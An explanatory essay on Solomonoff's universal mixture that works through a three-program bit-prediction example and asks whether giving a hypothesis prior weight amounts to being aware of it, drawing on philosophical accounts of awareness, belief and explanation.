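# Giving a hypothesis prior weight and recognising what it means

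## What is a universal mixture, and what does it mean for a hypothesis to have weight in it?

A universal mixture is an idealised method of prediction. It averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, devised it around 1960. Researchers in computer science, statistics and philosophy have since used it as a standard for judging practical ways of learning from experience.

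Because the mixture covers every program, it also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet. Giving weight to a program may be enough for an agent to consider the possibility that the program describes, or the agent may also need the concepts to understand that possibility.

### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose observations arrive as a string of bits, zeros and ones, and the task is to give a probability to the next bit. Weather readings, share prices and text can all be encoded in binary. The hope behind the approach, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes it, is that every real problem of inference can take this form.

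A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses about where the bits come from and gives each a prior weight, its share before any observation. Bayes' rule determines how the weights change, but not which hypotheses to include or what weights they start with. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) derives both the hypotheses and their prior weights from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In the version most authors now use, the machine reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output on another, where it cannot change what it has written. Each program is a hypothesis, and its prediction is whatever the machine writes when running it.

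A program of n bits gets the weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. This favours simplicity, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives it from indifference. Suppose all 1,024 strings of ten bits get equal weight. If the machine needs to read only a particular two-bit program before it starts printing some sequence, the other eight bits can be anything, so 256 of the strings, or a quarter, print that sequence. A three-bit program begins only 128 of the strings, or an eighth. These shares stay the same for longer strings. A program's weight is also the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

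Adding up the weights gives Solomonoff's formula. For any finite string x,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal if dropping bits from its end would stop it from printing x, a condition that keeps padded copies out of the sum. M(x) is the prior probability of observing x, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 stands for x followed by a 1. (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to slightly less than M(x). Rescaling repairs this.)

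The same predictor has a second form, which is often easier to work with:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

In this version, a hypothesis ν can assign probabilities as well as certainties. It gives x the probability ν(x), and its prior weight is w(ν). Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets w(ν) to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program for ν. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the two constructions yield the same class of predictors. Chance needs no special treatment, because a program that copies the rest of its input tape to its output behaves like a fair coin when that input is random.

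### Three programs and four bits

Imagine a machine that reads its programs as follows.

- Program A is the two bits 10. It prints 010101… for ever. Its weight is 1/4.
- Program B is the three bits 110. It repeats the block 0100 for ever. Its weight is 1/8.
- Program C is the single bit 0. It copies the rest of the input, and so acts as a fair coin. Its weight is 1/2.

Inputs that begin with 111 lead to all the other programs, which share the last eighth of the weight. The example leaves them out to keep the arithmetic short.

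Now the bits 0, 1, 0 arrive. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the data, then divide each product by their total, here 7/16, so that the results add up to one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to 010 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Weight × probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Posterior after 010 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
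| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Posterior if the next bit is 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The mixture's probability for a 1 is the average of the three predictions, weighted by the posteriors: 4/7 + 0 + 1/14 = 9/14, or about 64%. If a 0 comes instead, A is ruled out permanently and the coin's weight is halved. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, B rises to 4/5, even though it started with the least weight of the three.

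*Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) expresses the same score in bits. Each model's total is its own length plus the bits needed to encode the data it failed to predict. After 010, the total is 2 bits for A, 3 for B and 4 for C (1 for its length and 3 for the three tosses). Each additional bit halves the weight, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, as in the table. The fourth bit of data adds one bit to C's total and none to B's.

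B already has influence before that fourth bit, in the sense that removing it from the mixture would change the predictions. The probability of a 1 after 010 is 9/14 with B and would be 9/10 without it.

The calculation used only the bits each program prints and their probabilities, not what A, B or C might describe. B could model a guard who walks past a sensor in one hour out of four, a turning wheel with one painted spoke among four, or nothing in particular, and every figure in the table would be the same. Whether and how a program describes the world is a separate question.

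### What positive weight guarantees

The main theorem about the mixture takes two lines to prove. ξ(x) is a sum of terms none of which is negative, and one of those terms is w(ν) · ν(x). The sum cannot be smaller than any one of its terms, so for every hypothesis ν and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

This is the dominance property. In B's case, the mixture assigns every sequence at least an eighth of the probability that B assigns it.

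Logarithms turn this into a statement about prediction errors. The log loss of a predictor on one bit is log2(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the bit that came. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their log losses add, and the total loss on a string x is log2(1/ξ(x)). Dominance then says

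total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of ν + log2(1/w(ν)).

For B the extra term is log2(8), or 3 bits. It is 3 bits after ten observations and 3 bits after ten billion.

Suppose that B is right and the sequence repeats 0100. B has no loss. The three-program mixture has lost a total of 1.19 bits after 010, 2.68 after the fourth bit and 2.83 after the fifth, and the total then approaches its limit of 3 bits without passing it. (Including the omitted programs could only raise the mixture's probability and so lower its loss.) Without B, the fourth bit eliminates A and leaves only the coin, so the loss grows by one bit with every further observation. Giving B a prior weight of one eighth therefore keeps the total loss finite. If B's prior were zero, no evidence could raise it, because updating multiplies the prior and the result would always be zero.

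The inequality holds for all hypotheses at once and on every sequence, whether or not ν generated it. Stronger results follow when a computable process μ generates the data. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) restates Solomonoff's 1978 theorem that the expected squared errors in the mixture's probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most K(μ) · (ln 2)/2. Because this sum is finite, the expected errors must tend to zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) similarly concludes that the expected excess log loss per observation tends to zero.

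These guarantees limit the total error but not when the errors occur, and the limit can be large. Three bits is small only because B is a three-bit program. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture for ever, where the picture takes about a million bits to describe. The general bound permits around a million errors, although anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Hutter needs a sharper theorem to show that the mixture does too. A hypothesis with a very long program may have almost no effect on predictions until competing hypotheses with shorter programs have failed.

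### An ideal that no computer can run

Computing M(x) would require knowing whether each program will ever print x. No general method can determine this, because Turing's halting problem is undecidable. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach M(x) from below, but there is never a point at which one learns how far the estimate is from M(x).

Solomonoff has a short argument that no technique could make a predictor both computable and able to learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor's error is then at least one half at every step. But the sequence is computable, because a program can print it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. The universal mixture gives that program positive weight and so learns the sequence.

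Practical systems can only approximate the mixture, and approximation can badly weaken the guarantee for each hypothesis. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture itself, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. If a hypothesis of weight w is true, the predictor can have additional squared error of the order of η/w. For B, this multiplies η by 8. For a hypothesis whose shortest program has 100 bits, it multiplies η by about 10^30. Their example predictor matches the mixture except after a history to which the mixture gives very low probability, when it switches to 50/50 predictions. This adds almost no loss on average because the history rarely occurs, but if the true hypothesis makes that history certain, the predictor fails repeatedly. Averaged over all hypotheses by prior weight,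 the additional error is only of the order of η, so a system can score very well overall while effectively giving no weight to a hypothesis that has weight in the ideal mixture.

The weights also depend on the choice of machine. A machine that read 10 as B and 110 as A would also be universal, but after 010 it would give a 1 a probability of 5/14 instead of the original's 9/14. In Neth's example, the Python program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But one can design a language in which the reverse is true, and a mixture built on that language may predict a one after ten zeros.

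The usual reply is that any universal machine can simulate any other after reading a fixed prefix, so changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor, whose effect becomes negligible with enough data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that the mixture succeeds in the limit even for terrible choices of machine. But the limit may be far off. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a bad enough choice makes the error bounds arbitrarily large, and Neth adds that the computable approximations, which are all that anyone could use, do not always converge with one another. Solomonoff spent years looking for a neutral machine, then decided that he did not need one, because a forecaster can use the choice of machine to build in what is already known.

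Every universal machine assigns positive weight to every computable hypothesis, but how much depends partly on the machine's design.

### From weight to awareness

Hutter uses this universal coverage to resolve an old puzzle about new theories. Astronomers had measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein found general relativity, which explains it. A Bayesian whose list of hypotheses lacked general relativity would have had to add it afterwards, with no obvious rule for choosing its prior and some doubt about whether existing evidence could count in its favour. In the universal mixture, the theory has weight 2^(−K) from the start. Hutter writes that the class covers all hypotheses, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones", so in theory nobody ever needs to enlarge it. Rathmanner and Hutter also say the class "already contains any reasonable hypothesis", but they grant that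 any approximation will use only part of it.

These claims are sound as claims about prediction and confirmation because of the dominance property, but the language used around them is sometimes stronger than that. Hutter says that a mixture converging on a computable sequence "recognizes the structure of the sequence", and Solomonoff listed as one of the method's merits that its many models offer many ways to understand the data. In the three-program example, B's posterior on B's sequence climbs from 4/5 to 8/9 to 16/17, whether or not anyone or anything involved could say that the bits record a guard on his rounds.

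Physicists in 1850 had no awareness of general relativity. Awareness of a possibility means having conceived of it, which is different from judging it likely or unlikely. A universal mixture given the astronomical records of 1850 would still have assigned positive weight to a program that computes the planets' positions from Einstein's equations. If that program was right, the mixture's extra loss compared with the program's would have had a fixed upper limit. Whether positive weight also amounts to awareness is a separate question.

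## How does being aware of a hypothesis differ from giving it weight?

In *Awareness*, a survey of formal work on the subject, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Schipper's example is a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner is uncertain whether there will be a lawsuit, which might take $20 off the price, and has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. A possible buyer is uncertain about the innovation and has never thought of a lawsuit.

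If the owner can think about a lawsuit happening, they can also think about it not happening, so awareness of a statement brings awareness of its denial. Probability works differently, because raising the probability of a statement lowers the probability of its denial. Awareness also has no degrees in Schipper's treatment, so the owner has either conceived of the lawsuit or not. Weight can take any value from 0 to 1, and program B's weight, for example, rose from 1/8 to 4/5.

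### Implicit and explicit belief

The best-known formal account of awareness began with a problem in standard models of belief. These models represent an agent's beliefs by the states of the world the agent considers possible, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. Every theorem of mathematics is true in all of them, so in these models the agent believes every theorem. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) develops logics better suited to people and machines with limited powers of reasoning. One of these logics is based on the idea that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

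In the full version of 1988, which Schipper sets out in detail, each agent has a set of states that it considers possible and a list of the sentences that it is aware of. The agent implicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in all the states it considers possible. It explicitly believes the sentence if the sentence is also on its list:

explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness.

The firm has four possible states, because the lawsuit and the innovation may each happen or not. Neither the owner nor the buyer can tell which state is actual, so both consider all four possible. "There will be a lawsuit or there will not" is true in all four, so both believe it implicitly. Only the owner believes it explicitly, because the buyer's list has no sentences about lawsuits.

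Schipper explains that the states in such a model are best read as an outside analyst's description, to which the agent usually has no access. This is how the buyer can consider states with a lawsuit possible without ever having thought of one. The programs in a universal mixture are harder to classify. An idealised agent that uses the mixture does have access to them, since it can run each one and score its predictions. But it may be no more able to recognise what a program is about than the buyer is to think of the lawsuit.

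Suppose the 1s in program B's sequence mark the hours when a guard passes a sensor, and after a long run of data, nearly all the weight is on B. An analyst who knows about the guard could say the agent implicitly believes that the guard will pass on schedule. The agent's list can include "The next bit will be 1", because the agent works with bits, but the arithmetic of the mixture doesn't add a sentence about guards. On this account, weight on an opaque hypothesis, one that the agent can run but not interpret, is at most implicit belief.

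The model does not specify what puts a sentence on the list. Lorini and Song (2022) offer one answer with a logic that computes an agent's awareness from its belief base, the stored beliefs from which its other beliefs follow. If a mixture agent's belief base contains entries such as "program 110 has weight 1/8", a rule of this kind would make the agent aware of programs and weights, but not of guards.

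Many economists define awareness without using a list. Modica and Rustichini, whose work Schipper surveys, count an agent as aware of a statement if it knows the statement or knows that it does not know it. An agent that always knew what it did not know would therefore be aware of every statement. A mixture agent that can read its own weights comes close to this for statements about programs. If it does not know that program B is right, it can tell this from B's weight. But it has no weight for the statement that a guard passes every four hours, so it cannot check in the same way whether it knows that statement.

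The formula for explicit belief also has critics. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, argues that it faces two critical problems and proposes a different framework. A simple sum shows one reason for doubt. Most adults are aware of 17, of 23 and of multiplication, and the product is 391 in every possible state. If being aware of the parts of a sentence is enough for being aware of the whole, which is a common assumption in this literature, the formula gives them all an explicit belief that 17 × 23 = 391. Few of them have that belief until they do the multiplication. They have the concepts and lack only the calculation. (Whether an agent that cannot interpret a hypothesis also lacks only calculation is harder to settle.)

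### How awareness grows

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two ways of becoming aware of new possibilities. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the cinema. You know the film will be French or German, and you have thought of thrillers and comedies, so you have four possibilities in mind. Then you remember that your French and German are poor, and that the dialogue might be easy or hard. Each possibility then splits in two, which is called refinement. If it occurs to you instead that the film might be a drama, you add a French drama and a German drama to the original four. This is called expansion, and it shows that your original list was incomplete.

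Steele and Stefánsson's formal model in *Beyond Uncertainty* builds possibilities from basic propositions such as "French" and "thriller". Refinement makes some possibilities longer, as when "French thriller" becomes "French thriller with hard dialogue". Expansion adds possibilities without making any of them longer.

A universal mixture gives weight to every program from the start, and data only shift weight among them. If giving weight to a program were the same as being aware of what it describes, an agent with such a mixture could never conceive of anything new.

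Under Steele and Stefánsson's test, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into its decision immediately, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The test is deliberately broad, and people can fail it because they are absent-minded as well as because they lack a concept.

In one sense, an agent that uses the mixture has factored B in, because B affects its predictions. But Steele and Stefánsson mean a decision table, with a column for each relevant state of the world and a value for each outcome. In another of their examples, somebody choosing between renting and buying a flat adds a column for the landlord selling it. An agent that cannot interpret B passes the test for the bits, because it can have a column for "the next bit is 1". It fails the test for the guard, because it cannot use B to fill in a column for "a guard passes" or work out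 how much that would matter to it.

The agent in their model takes each basic proposition to be a simple fact about the world, such as that the film is French. The theorists treat these propositions as abstract placeholders to keep the model general, but this doesn't mean the agent can be aware of a proposition without interpreting it.

### New ideas and new conclusions

Awareness growth is easy to confuse with a logical update, which is a change of credence that comes purely from reasoning about possibilities one has already conceived of. When someone first hears the idea that we live in a computer simulation, their awareness grows, because they now know of another way the world could be. If they later learn the simulation argument, which makes it likely under certain assumptions that we are simulated, they make a logical update, because they were already aware of the possibility and only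 their credence in it changes.

People often become aware of a new idea and change their credence in a hypothesis at the same time. Someone who has thought of simulations only as a kind of video game may realise that scientists could also run them to study the past. This refines the earlier idea, and it may also raise the person's credence that we are in a simulation, because it gives another reason for running them. Learning Newton's second law, F = ma, can have both effects too. Most people would not have thought of the equation, but someone who had never seen it could have pictured an object that never slows down after a push in empty space, and thought this improbable. For that person, the equation is a new idea, and becoming more confident about the object is a logical update.

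Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a government will fall within a year, and finds records of 200 comparable cases. The government fell in 10 of them, twice because of the chaos after a natural disaster. The forecaster looks only at the totals and answers 5%. Then an earthquake strikes, the government falls, and the forecaster realises they had never thought of disasters as a cause. This is awareness growth, but the 5% already included the risk from disasters, since it would have been 4% without those two falls in the records.

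Disasters therefore influenced the forecast even though the forecaster did not recognise them. It is often unclear how well a forecast covers unimagined causes, because a base rate includes them only in the proportion in which they happened to occur in past cases.

An opaque hypothesis also has influence without being recognised, but the agent can run B separately, score it, and calculate what the mixture would predict without it. The forecaster had only a total in which disasters were invisible. But the forecaster understands earthquakes once someone mentions them, whereas pointing out program 110 to the agent would not tell it what the program is about.

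### Awareness as telling possibilities apart

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) treats expansion as a kind of refinement. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. In de Canson's model, this person also entertains a third possibility, "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Hearing about short stories splits the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still". On this account, all awareness growth is an increase in discernment, the ability to tell apart possibilities one used to lump together.

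Many philosophers distrust catch-alls, such as the hypothesis that the true theory of physics is one nobody has yet formulated, because they see no principled way to give them a probability. De Canson replies that we can know useful things about a possibility without knowing its content. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, "something else" may well be the best guess. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have failed may be confident that today's will fail too.

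A universal mixture sets the probability of a catch-all hypothesis by rule, though the number depends on the choice of machine. In the three-program example, the programs left out of the calculation are in effect the catch-all, and they share one eighth of the weight.

Steele and Stefánsson's deeper objection is that, to grasp "every other way the world might be", an agent would have to conceptualise possibilities that, by assumption, it cannot articulate. They also want a model that allows for agents who do not suspect they have missed anything. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever an agent thinks it may have left out, but only for agents who expect their awareness to grow.

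De Canson holds that someone who wrongly believes that all books are novels or poetry has made a mistake about what is necessarily true, and that Bayesian theory already has trouble with such mistakes. De Canson also doubts that anyone can state precisely what makes a possibility intelligible. Being able to list every instance is too strict a test, since nobody can list every novel, and being able to recognise an instance on sight is too weak, because anyone can recognise a book that is neither a novel nor poetry. A layperson who hears from a physicist that the fundamental theory may be supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else understands none of these possibilities, even though only "something else" is a catch-all.

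That layperson is in much the same position as an agent with opaque hypotheses, who lists them separately and has a credence in each. De Canson's framework records the logical relations between propositions and how probable they are, but it cannot mark one as less well understood than another. In this framework, the agent is aware of "B is right" if it is one of the agent's propositions.

B's bits fit a guard and a turning wheel equally well, so B includes both worlds with a guard and worlds with a wheel. An agent that learns to tell them apart has split B into finer possibilities, which is awareness growth by de Canson's definition. An agent with an opaque hypothesis is aware of a coarse possibility, a world that yields these bits, and it makes finer distinctions as it learns what might produce them.

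### Attitudes to what has not come to mind

Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. The argument begins with Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that conceiving of new possibilities should not change the ratios between your credences in the old ones. If you thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, you should still think so after it occurs to you that the film might be a drama.

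Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. You know of no other tenants, so "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" both have a credence of one half. Then you realise there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism would keep those two credences equal, which leaves zero credence that the other tenant is singing. Steele and Stefánsson have proposed a restricted rule that drops this requirement when the new possibility bears on one of the old ones more than on the other. Their rule permits sensible credences, such as 40% for the landlord, 40% for Bob and 20% for the other tenant.

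The restricted rule gives the wrong result in a coin example. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence piece, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and "lion" a credence of one half each. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. By the same reasoning as before, heads and "lion" should stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 20%, heads and "lion" get 40% each, which puts tails at 60%. But the coin is fair, so heads and tails should stay equal, and only your credence in "lion" should fall.

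Your credences had the same pattern in both stories, but the right response was different. Mahtani concludes that your credences cannot have been your whole state of mind, and that you already had some attitude to the other tenant and to Stonehenge. Differences in surprise are further evidence. Even if it had never occurred to you that the singer might be another tenant, you will be only mildly surprised to learn this on a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation. You will be astonished to learn it in the small flat of close friends who have never mentioned anyone else.

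These attitudes either consist of dispositions or cause them. According to Mahtani, whether they count as credences depends on what a credence is supposed to measure. They do not count if it measures conscious conviction, but they may if it measures how you would bet, because the offer of a bet would bring the possibility to mind. If a credence is whatever best explains your behaviour, perhaps you could have one in something you could never become conscious of.

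A universal mixture fits this behavioural reading well. If a 0 follows 010, the three-program mixture's log loss on that bit is about 1.5 bits, compared with 3.3 bits without B. B's weight reduces the loss whether or not anyone can interpret B. On the betting reading, the answer depends on the bet. The agent can price a bet on the next bit, but B doesn't help it price a bet on whether a guard will pass, because the agent does not know that B has anything to do with guards.

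Mahtani's examples do not raise this difficulty, because everyone in them knows what a tenant is and understands the new possibility as soon as it comes up. Mahtani does not try to cover radically new concepts, as general relativity would have been in 1850. The argument is also about attitudes and does not have to settle what to call awareness. One can accept that the guest had some attitude to the other tenant all along and still call the guest unaware.

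### Believing what one does not understand

People accept many ideas that they only half understand. Sperber (1997) explains this in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* by distinguishing two ways of holding a belief. The mind stores intuitive beliefs as plain data and uses them freely as premises. It stores a reflective belief inside another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "the teacher says that …" or "there is a proof that …".

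In one of Sperber's examples, a girl called Lisa thinks "Sun" is the name of a single object. Her science teacher tells the class that there are millions of suns. Lisa trusts the teacher but lacks the general concept of a sun, so she cannot store the claim as plain data, only as the thought that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. She will repeat the claim and can draw a few conclusions from it. Sperber says we can think about such concepts without being able to think with them.

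People can also use an idea they only half understand. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* describes a child who hears about negative numbers for the first time. She understands that they have a minus sign and can be used in arithmetic, but not quite what such numbers could be.

An agent can likewise operate B without understanding it, and could believe that whatever program 110 describes is probably the case. Its reason for believing this would be B's record of successful prediction rather than the teacher's authority. The agent could use the predicted bits as ordinary data but treat the rest of the hypothesis as a quoted claim, without reasoning freely from it. Sperber regards this kind of caution as good design, because someone who reasons freely from half-understood claims may contradict themselves without noticing.

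Sperber's account would therefore allow an agent to hold a reflective belief about an opaque hypothesis, but only if the agent can represent its own hypotheses and form beliefs about them. A system that only adds up weighted probabilities does not do this, so it may give B a weight of 4/5 without having any belief, reflective or otherwise, about B.

Sperber has debated such cases for years with the philosopher François Recanati, who holds that a half-understood idea has a definite content and that accepting one is ordinary belief. On that view, Lisa may simply believe that there are millions of suns. But if she does not fully grasp the content of her belief, something besides her own understanding must determine it, such as how her teacher and other English speakers, who know what a sun is, use the word. No such community determines what a program in the mixture means, since the program is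 included only because every program is. Unless something else determines what B is about, the agent has no definite claim about the world to believe.

Moya and Grimaltos (2013) set a stricter standard for belief in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*. They argue that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, and that a sentence's usual meaning can differ from the content of the belief it expresses. By that standard, an agent could accept that program 110 is right without believing anything about guards.

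### Weight, influence and recognition

Part of the disagreement is over which of three conditions to call "awareness". The papers do not use this division, but it helps to sort their accounts. A hypothesis may have prior weight, it may influence the agent's predictions or choices, and the agent may recognise it. An agent recognises a hypothesis if it can tell what the hypothesis implies about the world and can answer questions about the things the hypothesis describes. The examples show that a hypothesis can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

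| Case | Prior weight | Influence | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program B after 010, for an agent that cannot interpret it | 1/8 | Yes | No |
| Program A after 0100, for the same agent | 1/4 | No, because the fourth bit ruled A out | No |
| Natural disasters in the forecast | None of their own | Yes | No |
| A flat Earth, for someone who understands the idea and gives it zero credence | None | No | Yes |

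On de Canson's account, giving a hypothesis weight is enough for awareness of it, as long as the hypothesis is a separate item among the agent's propositions. Disasters were not a separate item for the forecaster, so the forecaster gained awareness on hearing of the earthquake. On the behavioural reading of Mahtani's attitudes, awareness depends on influence. Schipper's notion of conception is closer to recognition, and so is Steele and Stefánsson's test when the decision depends on guards rather than bits. For Fagin and Halpern, the answer depends on which sentences are on the list, which could include "program 110 is right" without any sentence about a guard. Sperber's reflective beliefs require the ability to think about one's own hypotheses. Giving hypotheses weight does not provide this ability, and an agent can have it while recognising very little of what they mean.

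Recognition comes in degrees, unlike awareness in Schipper's treatment. Lisa can say that there are many suns and that they resemble the Sun, but she may have no idea that the stars are suns. An agent that partly understood B might realise that something passes a sensor once every four hours without realising that it is a person. How much more the agent could recognise depends on what the program contains.

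## What does a program in the mixture say about the world, and what can no program say?

A program in a universal mixture is a list of instructions for a machine. An instruction such as "add 1 to register A" has a definite meaning only inside the machine, where it determines what the machine does next. A hypothesis in physics includes claims about what exists, such as that electrons exist, and no machine instruction is a claim of that kind. On this argument, a program becomes a hypothesis about the world only when somebody interprets it.

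Equations need interpretation too. Newton's law F = ma has the same form as P = IV, which gives the power an electrical device uses. Students know that one is about force and the other about power because teachers and textbooks tell them what the letters stand for. The programs in the mixture have no such explanation, and they are harder to read than equations. To find curved space in a program that computes the orbits of the planets, a reader might have to work through millions of instructions, reconstruct the geometry they carry out, and then decide what that geometry describes.

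A program can contain more than its output. Suppose two programs print the same positions of Mercury, but one stores them in a table and the other computes them from Einstein's equations. While the second program runs, part of its memory holds a number that rises and falls with Mercury's distance from the Sun. Changing that number changes the later output, much as moving the planet would change later observations. A patient astronomer could find this number in the second program, but the table has no equivalent. The two programs' weights in the mixture depend only on their lengths and predictions.

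### What a program contains but never prints

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, makes the best-known case that programs have consequences for things nobody can observe. Suppose you send a photon towards one of the voids between superclusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, you will eventually be unable to interact with the photon, even in principle. Yudkowsky argues that you should still believe it exists, because the simplest laws that fit your evidence imply that it does.

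A law that made photons vanish once they were out of reach would need extra code. If that code took 20 bits, the program containing it would have about a millionth of the weight of the program without it. The ratio would never change, since both programs print the same observations. Adding galaxies would barely lower a program's weight, because its length depends on the laws it contains. Simulating another billion galaxies takes more memory but hardly any more code.

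Yudkowsky calls this "belief in the implied invisible". Believing for no reason that this particular photon hit a speck of dust on its way out would be belief in an additional invisible, which no general law would support. The distinction can matter in practice. Someone deciding whether to send colonists too far away for any news to come back needs a view on whether the ship will still exist when it arrives.

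The argument works well for a reader who already knows that the equations are about light. A commenter on the essay noted that Solomonoff induction "doesn't even mention photons". It supplies general laws, which one then uses to talk about photons. Yudkowsky says that your probability for the laws carries over to the photon if you believe the logical implications of what you believe. In Fagin and Halpern's terms, you then believe in the photon implicitly, and explicitly only if you are also aware of photons. Physicists had the concept of light long before they had the equations, but an agent that searches through all programs finds the equations first and may never get the concept.

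To predict what one observer sees, a program also needs a part that locates the observer in the simulated universe and converts what happens there into bits. This part reads only what reaches the observer, so it doesn't help identify which part of the program's memory represents the departed photon.

### Compression and explanation

Gregory Chaitin, who founded algorithmic information theory independently of Solomonoff, defines understanding in a way that seems to leave nothing for an interpreter to add. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), he argues that comprehension is compression. On this view, a scientific theory is a program for calculating the observations, and it explains them only if it is smaller than they are. He finds the idea in Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that every set of facts obeys some law if the law can be as complicated as you like. In *Irreducible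 Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, Chaitin concludes that a theory as long as its data is worthless, because such a theory always exists.

Program B does very well by this standard, since its three bits reproduce a thousand observations or a million. An agent that has B would understand those bits about as well as anyone could, but it is less clear that it would understand the guard. Somebody who knows about the guard can connect the bits with footsteps in the corridor, a name on the payroll and a torch moving behind the windows. Chaitin could reply that these are further data, and that the shortest program for all the data together would probably have a single part that produces the guard's effects. That is plausible, and a good reason to expect programs that fit richer data to have more structure. But the agent would not learn from compression what that part stands for.

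In one of the passages that Chaitin quotes in support, Einstein wrote in 1950 that comprehending phenomena means reducing them to "something already known or (apparently) evident", which requires more than compression. A three-bit program is a large reduction, but it need not reduce the observations to anything the agent already knows. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects instead that Chaitin allows too few kinds of description. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no exact description much shorter than itself, yet "a fair coin" is a good scientific account of it.

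The physicist David Deutsch argues that it is possible to summarise facts without understanding them. In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines memorising a formula that gives the position of every planet at any time. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the astronomical archives, but he thinks it expresses no more understanding of why the planets move as they do. General relativity does express that understanding, because it explains gravity by the curvature of space and time. Its predictions are only some of the consequences of that explanation.

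Deutsch then supposes that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. We could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn that the ship would explode on take-off. We could not use the oracle to find out how to prevent the explosion, or to design the ship in the first place. It would save us the cost of laboratories and test flights, but we would still need theories to decide what to ask. Deutsch remarks that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out.

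This may underrate what a perfect predictor could do. Engineers could submit a billion random designs and keep one that it predicted would fly, without knowing why. They would still have to describe each design and test flight in a form the predictor could use, and know which predictions meant a successful flight.

A universal mixture differs from Deutsch's oracle because its programs can be inspected. If one of them works by computing the curvature of space and time, a reader who could follow it might recover the explanation. Deutsch's criticism applies to the mixture's predictions, and also to the programs as long as nobody can read them.

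Deutsch (2016) later went further and argued that predictions with no explanation cannot exist, because a testable theory must at least explain which factors would spoil a test. Program B has no such explanation. If a cleaner unplugs the sensor, the 1s stop, and the first missing 1 permanently reduces B's weight to zero. A person who believed in the guard would check the plug. The mixture's predictions would recover, because it also contains longer programs that print B's pattern up to that hour and zeros afterwards. But B does not distinguish a guard who stays at home from a sensor that fails, because both produce the same bit.

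### Predictions do not reveal the components

A mixture's predictions do not determine which programs are in it or how much weight each has. For example, a mixture could give weight one half to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, the first bit is certainly 0, and under the second, it is certainly 1. Under both, the remaining bits are fair coin tosses. A string of n bits that begins with 0 has probability 2^(−(n−1)) under the first hypothesis and zero under the second, so the mixture gives it the average, 2^(−n). Strings that begin with 1 get the same probability from the mixture. A single fair coin hypothesis also gives every string of n bits probability 2^(−n), so it makes the same predictions as the mixture.

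The fair coin and the pair give different accounts of the world, however. With the fair coin, chance decides the first bit, whereas with the pair, something fixed the bit in advance and we don't know which way. We can describe the machine in the three-program example either way, because we could split the copying program C into two programs, 00 and 01, with weights of 1/4 each. After the data 010, program 01 is ruled out, program 00 has the posterior of 1/7 that C had in the table, and no other figure changes.

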